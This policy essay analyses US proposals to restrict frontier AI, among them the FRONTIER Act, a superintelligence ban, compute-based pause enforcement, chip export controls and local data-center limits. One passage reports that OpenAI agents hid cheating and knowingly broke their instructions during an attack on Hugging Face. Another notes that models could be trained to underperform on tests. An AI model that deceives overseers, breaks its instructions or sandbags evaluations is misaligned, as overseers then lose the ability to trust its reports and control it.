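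There are better reasons to think he might sign something. His administration is already considering mandatory incident reports, and the companies that signed his Accord accepted that parts of it may become law. He has wanted to preempt state AI laws since 2025, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would do some of that. It would also give the emergency power to his own Secretary of Commerce. He would not have to endorse a bill, because it becomes law without his signature if he does nothing for ten days, excluding Sundays, while Congress is in session.

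Trahan's new version weakens this case. Floor preemption denies the president most of what he wanted from the bill, and the clause on exclusive means would still limit the broad power over AI companies that he claimed in September. He is therefore least likely to sign the version most likely to unite Democrats. He might accept incident reports and audits, but his June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and little suggests that he would accept a statute built around stopping models.

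One way to avoid the pledge is to pass a bill before January, while Republicans still run Congress and no bill could count as Democratic-led. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that his kill-switch bill "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. But in late November the bill was still in committee, with little more than a month left.

### Routes around a veto

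Putting a measure in a must-pass bill can help it survive a veto. In December 2020 the president vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him nine days later, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. Many Republicans who would not normally defy him did so because they wanted the rest of the bill.

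Attempts to attach a provision can fail, as the attempt to add preemption did in 2025. Limits on chip exports have a better chance this year because the House leaders of both parties support adding them.

Funding for the government's AI testing center, which Wiblin suggests, is a more promising addition than an emergency power. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times the center's present budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The funding would help with the shortage of expertise without restricting any model.

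The Senate also confirms cabinet secretaries and many other senior officials by a simple majority. From January, Democrats could reject a nominee without Republican help, or delay one until the administration made a concession on AI. This leverage depends on vacancies, so it doesn't apply to officials already in office, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The FRONTIER Act would add little to this leverage, because the Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary directly.

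Hearings are the easiest route, since they need neither the president's approval nor Republican votes. Committees can demand documents and make executives testify under oath. Wiblin would ask which models the companies are training now and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. After the election, Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for all their subpoenas. Incoming committee leaders disagree about who should hold the hearings, and some have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.

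A committee cannot order a company to stop training a model, but it could subpoena information that companies have not chosen to disclose. The state laws have so far revealed little of that information.

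## The proposed ban on superintelligence

The FRONTIER Act would let a company train and release any model unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want advanced AI development to be restricted by default. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid superintelligence permanently and halt work on other advanced models until a new federal department had written rules for them. They introduced it on September 23, 2026, and it was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It has almost no chance of passing before this Congress ends, but any serious attempt at a general halt would face the same problems.

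### What the bill forbids

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of Sanders's press release, a system counts as superintelligence if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

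The temporary pause relies on a compute threshold instead. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, puts it at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about twice as much to train even GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

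Setting up a department takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed. An AI department might move faster in an emergency, but it would have to hire scarce experts on government salaries. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition, because few agencies ever are, and a president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

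Individuals who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and the department could order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

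Some of the people who build these systems support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Employees rarely endorse a law that could dissolve their employer, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

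### Would it ban today's models?

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, first announced the bill on September 3. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from the same day, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and the company's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the bill as first described would have banned GPT-6 Astra.

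Three weeks later the sponsors had raised the threshold to a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Whether Astra meets it depends on which humans are the standard. Astra can translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems better than the average adult, who can do little of this. It is much harder to argue that Astra outperforms a specialist in each field, or a team on a project that takes several months. The result also depends on how a court divides human thought into domains, and on the software around the model, such as tools and a way to keep notes during a long task.

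The test about disempowering humanity is easier to apply to Astra, since there is no public evidence that any current model could overthrow a government. Breaking into Hugging Face was serious but fell far short of that. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, likes this test because it targets dangerous systems without guessing how they would work. The drawback is that a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could do something no system has ever done, and nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question.

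Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". This is the provision that current models come closest to violating.

Deceiving humans is one of them. Read literally, this covers almost every chatbot, because a chatbot can bluff in a card game when asked. A narrower reading would count only deception that nobody requested. OpenAI's agents probably meet even that standard, since Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

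Another is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Because the bill also uses the word "uplift", Mythos 5 would risk being banned unless the department decided to take its safeguards into account.

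The bill also lists the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said this was aimed at recursive self-improvement. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure deserves some caution, but even half of it would look like a substantial acceleration.

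If these readings are right, the leading companies would be violating the law on the day it took effect. Caleb Max, who heads the business-friendly National Artificial Intelligence Association, told TRT Haber that some executives might say they had already passed the bill's threshold, which would make it a ban on AI in practice. He also called the penalties ill-defined and probably unconstitutional. He has a point about the definitions, because courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they prohibit. The bill's reported standard of recklessness reduces this problem a little, since a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant consciously ignored a risk. But a law that every large developer is breaking also lets the government choose which one to prosecute, which should worry people who distrust the current administration.

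Sponsors could make the ban much clearer by naming specific tests and passing scores. That would also make it easier to evade, because a company could train a model to do badly on those tests.

### How officials would enforce a pause

A limit on computation is easier to enforce than a limit on ability, because large training runs need physical equipment. Three measures would provide most of the enforcement, and each covers a gap in the others.

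Officials would start by counting chips. A few firms design and manufacture the processors used for frontier training, so the government could require sellers to report who bought each chip and owners to report resales. Inspectors could then check a random sample of serial numbers.

The count is necessary but far from sufficient. Nvidia's H100, an older but still common chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. A run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 2,900 of these chips for 100 days and draw around four megawatts. A company with 100,000 chips serving customers could divert 3 percent of them to a banned run of that size. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 covers fewer models, but a run that large would require diverting 29 percent of the chips, which would be much harder to hide.

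So inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the training run. An inspector could later verify the run without having watched all of it, by repeating small parts to confirm that the records explained the snapshots. However, chips would need secure hardware or software to take the snapshots, and companies would want strong guarantees that nobody could steal a model through the inspection system.

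Before all this, a developer would have to apply for a license, giving its planned computation, data and safeguards. Cloud companies would refuse large jobs from customers without one. S. 2938, a milder Senate bill whose text congress.wiki reproduces, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they met its disclosure and other duties, and would fine violators at least $1 million per day. Because the bill applies at release, it needs far less surveillance than licensing, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes during training.

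Progress in algorithms makes any fixed computation threshold less effective over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 4 × 10^23, or roughly 130 H100s running for 100 days. If AI agents doubled the speed of this research, the requirement would fall to about 2 × 10^22 operations, which six H100s could perform in the same 100 days. These figures overstate how quickly the requirement would fall during a pause, because researchers discover many improvements by running large experiments, which a pause would forbid. Still, a pause that lasted years would need a falling threshold and increasingly intrusive inspection.

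The amount of computation used to train a model is also a poor measure of some specialized dangers. The sponsors warn that AI can create "never-before-seen viruses". Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute designed working viruses with AI in 2025, though these infect bacteria, not people. The pause would not cover the biological models they used, which were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. President Biden's order addressed this by setting a lower threshold for such models.

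### The China argument

Sanders has to answer the objection in Congress, including from Democrats, that restricting AI would help China get ahead. In March he had already introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centers, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the idea of a moratorium "idiocy" because it "simply means China's going to move quicker".

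An American law would not bind China, so Chinese developers would keep working and overtake the United States, which might never regain the lead. The world would still face the same dangerous technology, built by a government that Americans trust less than their own companies. If all of this is right, a unilateral halt would give up the American lead without making the world safer.

How quickly the United States would lose its lead depends partly on how large the lead is. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the country was "leading now over China by a lot". Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. By that estimate, a three-month pause would leave the United States ahead, but a pause of two and a half years, the time the consumer bureau needed, would last more than four times as long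 as the lead.

That comparison probably overstates how quickly China would pull ahead. Chinese companies learn from American models by studying their outputs and published methods, so a halt at the frontier would leave them less to copy. Catching up with a leader is also easier than leading, and Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips. These are good reasons to think the United States could withstand a pause of several months, but they do not justify an open-ended one.

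Sanders argues that the race is not worth winning, because the country that builds a superintelligence first gains nothing if nobody can control it. I think this argument is logically sound, but it will not persuade the many senators who believe American engineers will solve the problem of control.

The more promising reply is to make a halt conditional on an agreement with China. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Sanders bill would pause American development immediately and direct the State Department to seek international agreements, while Khanna would start with the agreement and asks for no ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without such a deal.

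Congress could combine the two by passing a halt that takes effect only when China accepts equivalent limits and inspectors can verify them. This would remove the fear that the United States would stop alone, but it would also let Beijing prevent the American halt from taking effect. If the president had to certify that China was complying, he could prevent it too, and President Trump said in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

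After President Xi's visit, the United States announced on September 25 a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Neither government agreed to limit any model. Incident reports are still a sensible place to start, because each side can benefit from learning about the other's accidents without trusting it to stop development. A verified halt would require far more cooperation, because foreign inspectors would have to enter data centers that both countries regard as strategic assets.

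### What happens after a pause

Some critics think a pause would make AI more dangerous even if every country observed it. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that the first models after a pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it, because chipmakers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime.

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used for leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year. At the lower rate, a two-year pause would allow a sixteenfold increase in one step. If algorithms also became eight times as efficient over those two years, as the eight-month halving time implies, the jump would be equivalent to roughly 128 times as much computation, and society would have no intermediate models to learn from.

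That is the worst case, and it assumes that companies keep buying chips for training runs they may not start. Investors would be foolish to fund all those purchases. More importantly, a pause need not be followed by unrestricted development. Regulators could let the permitted size of training runs double each year, or approve each new model separately, as the Sanders bill's charters would allow. The objection is strong against a six-month halt followed by no rules, but much weaker against a licensing system. Even with licensing, researchers would have spent the pause studying older models, and some problems may appear only in stronger ones.

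Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, raised the opposite worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), that a pause might never end. Officials are much more likely to be blamed for approving a disastrous model than for a medicine that no one invented. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, maintaining the pause would also require stricter controls in more countries, and Barnett feared where those controls could lead.

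Temporary restrictions on scientific research have not always ended. In October 2014 the federal government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding them in December 2017 after adopting a review process. But Congress has renewed its ban on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos every year since 1996. Neither measure is a close match for the proposed ban on superintelligence, because both limited public funding and not private research. Still, the embryo ban shows that a restriction with an expiry date can last for decades if renewing it is easier than defending its removal.

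AI companies would push much harder to end a pause than embryo researchers could, since they stand to lose billions, so a pause on ordinary advanced models is unlikely to become permanent. Sponsors could reduce that risk further by setting an end date that only a new vote could extend. Barnett's objection fully applies to superintelligence, because the Sanders bill bans it forever and doesn't specify any scientific finding that would lift the ban. Whether that is a flaw depends on how likely one thinks it is that people will ever learn to control such a system.

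### Asking for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed measures short of a ban in his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. *Pacing the Frontier*, a separate appeal, also calls for a slower pace rather than a ban.

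Slowing AI development by limiting how quickly training runs grow avoids the hardest question in the Sanders bill, which is how to define superintelligence. Most of the benefits still arrive, only later. But someone has to choose the speed, and a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. This probably explains why Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take without anyone else.

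Casar objects that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office went further on September 3, complaining that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their promises to halt. The complaint was a little unfair, since OpenAI had paused in August, but OpenAI set the terms of that pause itself, which is the kind of self-regulation Casar objects to. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, welcomed the sponsors' urgency but thought they had neglected alternatives such as independent bodies that would verify companies' safety practices. Amodei's evaluators are similar, and Congress could make them compulsory without deciding whether anyone may ever build a superintelligence.

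## Existing limits on chips and data centers

Every frontier developer needs advanced chips and data centers with enough electricity to run them, and the United States already restricts both. The federal government controls which chips can go abroad, while states and towns limit where companies can build data centers. A company that has the chips and the power may still train and release any model it likes, so neither limit is a binding restriction on frontier models. But both limits impose costs on a powerful industry, and the infeasibility thesis suggests that American politicians will not impose such costs.

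### How an export license works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of products that require a license to export to certain countries. A company that wants to sell a listed chip to a Chinese buyer tells the bureau what it is selling, how many and to whom. Depending on the published policy, officials then presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. Anyone who willfully exports a listed chip without a license can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as in the Sanders bill.

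The strictest controls apply to Macau and to 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. They also cover companies headquartered in those places, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid them by taking delivery in Singapore.

Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. That helps explain why Commerce could act so quickly against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

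### Chip rules since 2022

BIS issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, began offering Chinese customers a version with slower connections. A year later the bureau replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that the revision effectively extended the license requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been ordering through intermediaries.

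In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further and required a license to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, that could buy freely. Many other countries could expect licenses up to a national cap, and the most sensitive destinations could expect refusal.

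That rule would also have required developers to get a license to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). It would have let officials decide which countries could host the most capable American models, but it did not limit training in the United States.

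In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered friendly countries. Nobody ever enforced the rule. The administration kept the older controls on China that it had inherited (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)).

The Trump administration then loosened the China controls in December 2025, agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore good evidence of what the administration was willing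 to allow, but almost no evidence of how much computing power China gained.

### What the controls cost Nvidia

The clearest figures come from Nvidia's accounts. When the government began requiring a license for another of its chips, the H20, in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, but the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

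The total cost is much harder to estimate because it depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and Beijing has also discouraged them from buying American chips. The approved H200s that never shipped show that a license does not guarantee a sale. Nvidia still became the most valuable company in the world while the controls were in force. A restriction can cost a company billions of dollars without visibly damaging the economy, at least when demand elsewhere is this strong.

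### Renting what one cannot buy

Controls on chip sales left a gap because renting computing power to Chinese companies still appeared to be legal. As the rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centers that rented computing power to Chinese companies.

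On November 16, 2026, BIS issued an interim rule against the practice, and it took effect three days later. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows the data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. The owner of a data center abroad can also need permission if it starts renting out chips it installed years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exports to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil also need a license, with an exception for some American companies.

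The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that the limit equals the peak computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers rentals far too small for frontier training. It is odd that the department wants to require a license for renting 750 chips after approving the sale of more than a thousand times as many.

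The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The House passed that bill, but it has not become law. A data center operator could argue that BIS asked Congress for this power because it didn't have it. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, although companies relied on its earlier advice.

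### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress may soon write stricter chip controls into law through the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to add three chip bills to the final package on December 3, 2026. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and that version had no comparable chip provisions. As of December 4, Congress had neither passed the bill nor released the final text.

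The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues described the ban in a November draft as permanent, but Eastland later described it as lasting at least 18 months, which suggests that negotiators softened it. The ban would probably leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing because it is less advanced.

The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies such as ASML, a Dutch firm that expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose controls on those companies if necessary.

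The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, when the bill was close to being included in larger legislation, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. The announcement weakens the group's objection, which came from companies with an interest in avoiding the requirement.

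Nvidia had stopped a milder measure a year earlier. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Nvidia, with White House backing, got it removed from the 2025 defense bill. In January 2026, a House committee approved an earlier version of the Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

### Forty votes against data centers

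On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers count a few more measures.

These votes were lopsided, but turnout was small. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an advocacy group's analysis by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts 265,967 votes, 77 percent of them for restrictions. That is roughly the turnout in one congressional district, and organizers chose places where people were already angry. Still, an August poll cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that 75 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities,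 so these towns may not be unusual.

Measures restricting data centers ranged from 180-day pauses to bans. More than three quarters of voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, voted for a ban. A Kansas measure prohibits for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A common measure forbids sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, and the one in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion project that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

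A 25-megawatt cap on data centers does not limit how capable a model can be. A site of that size could run about 18,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in a little over five months. Such a cap would seriously inconvenience the largest developers, who now want far bigger sites, but a company could still train a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold while complying with the cap.

State law often protects projects that already have permits. In Ohio, which has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, those with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In early December there was still no reliable estimate of how much planned capacity the country had lost to these votes.

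### The Texas pause

The most important state action came in Texas, where Republican governor Greg Abbott on August 3, 2026, ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its electricity regulator to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90 percent of it for data centers (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The state's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts. Many of the projects would never have been built, since developers often file more requests than they can finance, but even a fifth of the requested demand would have doubled the peak load on the grid.

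The order had three large exemptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate all their own power, and sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid.

Abbott narrowed the exemptions on September 21 by telling environmental regulators to stop issuing permits to data centers as well. A site with its own gas plant still needs an air permit, so this largely prevented developers from avoiding the grid pause by generating their own power. Watchdog groups found in October that regulators had approved some construction permits anyway. The regulators resumed normal permitting in mid-November, and SpaceX received an air permit for a $24 billion data center soon afterwards (Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again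 following Abbott pause*). ERCOT planned to report on its audit on December 10, so its pause on new connections was probably still in force in early December.

Even for the projects it covered, the pause may have caused little delay. It postponed a planning study that ERCOT did not expect to complete until fall 2027, and developers of most of the projects hoped to open them by 2030, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). On that schedule, a delay of four or five months is unwelcome but hardly decisive.

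What states do next could matter more. Abbott lost his reelection race to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January and wants to keep it until legislators pass stricter rules. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, also supports a statewide moratorium, and Oregon has already paused certain permits.

### Why these limits have support

Politicians promote chip controls as a way to win a race with China. Competition with China is usually an argument against regulating American AI companies, but in this case it has persuaded members of both parties to restrict the most valuable American AI company. Supporters of data center limits cite electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Abbott presented his order as a defense of affordable power and a reliable grid, and in the same letter praised the state's "national leadership in technological innovation".

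People can support chip controls or data center limits without accepting any claim about AI risk. Someone who thinks AI is a passing fad and someone who thinks it could kill everyone can both vote for a 25-megawatt cap. This makes the coalitions large, but unreliable as allies for anyone who wants to restrict models. A senator who votes for chip controls to keep America ahead has a reason to oppose slowing American developers. A voter worried about electricity bills may lose interest once companies pay for their own power plants.

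In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question did not separate the two.

### Slower, or somewhere else?

Chip controls do not slow frontier development in the United States. They restrict sales to foreign buyers, and if they affect American developers at all, they probably leave them more chips to buy. Lower sales might eventually reduce Nvidia's research spending, but that effect would be small while the company can sell nearly everything it makes.

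The argument over data centers is more evenly balanced. People who think the limits only move construction can point to the rush of chips into Southeast Asia, which shows how quickly demand can move. In Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), Texas lawyers advised clients in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. Fermi America (2025) had already announced plans for a campus in the Texas Panhandle with 11 gigawatts of its own power. These are only plans, but they suggest that developers will go to great lengths to avoid waiting for the grid.

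But moving takes time and money, because a developer that leaves Sunbury has to find new land, power and permits, and the next town may hold a vote too. National Law Review's account of the ballot measures reports early signs that finished data centers and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to build. If so, computing power will cost more than it otherwise would, and developers will buy somewhat less of it. A few town bans cannot have this effect nationally, but multi-year moratoria in Texas, Ohio and other large states probably could.

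A general shortage of data centers might reduce the everyday benefits of AI before it slowed development of the most capable models, the work that worries safety researchers. Companies use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers, so a developer short of capacity could protect its main training run and instead raise prices, limit free users or postpone smaller projects. A shortage would also do nothing to stop a dangerous model in a data center that is already operating.

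The chip rules are more useful as preparation for a binding restriction, since enforcing a pause on training would start with counting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already defines which chips its export controls cover and expects sellers to investigate their customers. The Chip Security Act would add location tracking for exported chips. Congress would still have to extend these requirements to chips that stay in the United States, where the largest frontier developers keep most of their chips.

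## What restricting nuclear power and new medicines cost

The limits on chips and data centers are too recent for anyone to measure their long-term cost, but the restrictions on nuclear power and new medicines have a much longer record. Since 1954 an American company has needed a federal license to build and run a commercial reactor, and since 1962 it has had to prove that a new medicine works before selling it. Both restrictions bind powerful industries, which counts against the claim that such industries always escape regulation. It is harder to establish whether the costs of these restrictions exceeded their benefits.

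### How utilities stopped ordering reactors

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it. Opponents could contest both at public hearings. Regulators could also add requirements during construction, so a utility might install pipes to one standard and then have to replace them to meet another. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh each plant's environmental effects properly, and the commission issued almost no licenses for about 18 months. Congress moved licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974.

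Utilities had nearly stopped ordering new reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Orders peaked at about 40 in 1973, fell to four in 1975 and ended with two in 1978. On March 28, 1979, one of the plant's reactors partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby, but regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and ordered changes at plants across the country. The accident made a recovery in orders much less likely. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973.

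### How much of the collapse was regulation?

Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterwards, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Interest rates then rose steeply. Higher rates add more to the cost of a reactor than to that of most power plants, because nearly all the spending comes before the reactor earns anything. If a utility spends $1 billion in equal yearly installments over six years at 5 percent interest, the reactor costs $1.13 billion by the time it opens. If the same spending is spread over ten years at 12 percent, it costs about $1.75 billion. Each year of delay adds more interest when rates are high, so nobody can say exactly how much of the cost regulators caused.

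Some utilities also managed construction badly. In 1981 Pacific Gas and Electric discovered that it had used the wrong drawings for some earthquake supports at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A group of public utilities in Washington State started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs without interest in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). The cost per unit of capacity still more than doubled for American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island, so neither high interest rates nor the accident can explain that increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), attributed over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft"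 factors such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. But some of the supervision was there to satisfy regulators, so the soft costs cannot be fully separated from the cost of regulation.

Local politics also seems to have affected the cost of nuclear plants. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. The paper describes this evidence as only suggestive, but national interest rates cannot explain a difference between states.

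Regulation was probably a major cause of the collapse. But even without it, utilities probably would not have kept building at the pace of the early 1970s, because they no longer needed the electricity.

### Deaths from the fuel that replaced reactors

The largest estimate of life-years lost comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. They studied 34 countries that had built nuclear plants and found that the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the disaster than before it, which adds up to 389 missing reactors across all 34 over 38 years. They then used satellite measurements to estimate how much cleaner the air becomes near a nuclear plant after it opens, and converted the improvement into life-years. This gave about 816,000 life-years per plant and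 318 million for all the missing reactors. For the United States alone, they extended the pre-1986 trend and estimated 173 missing reactors and 141 million lost life-years.

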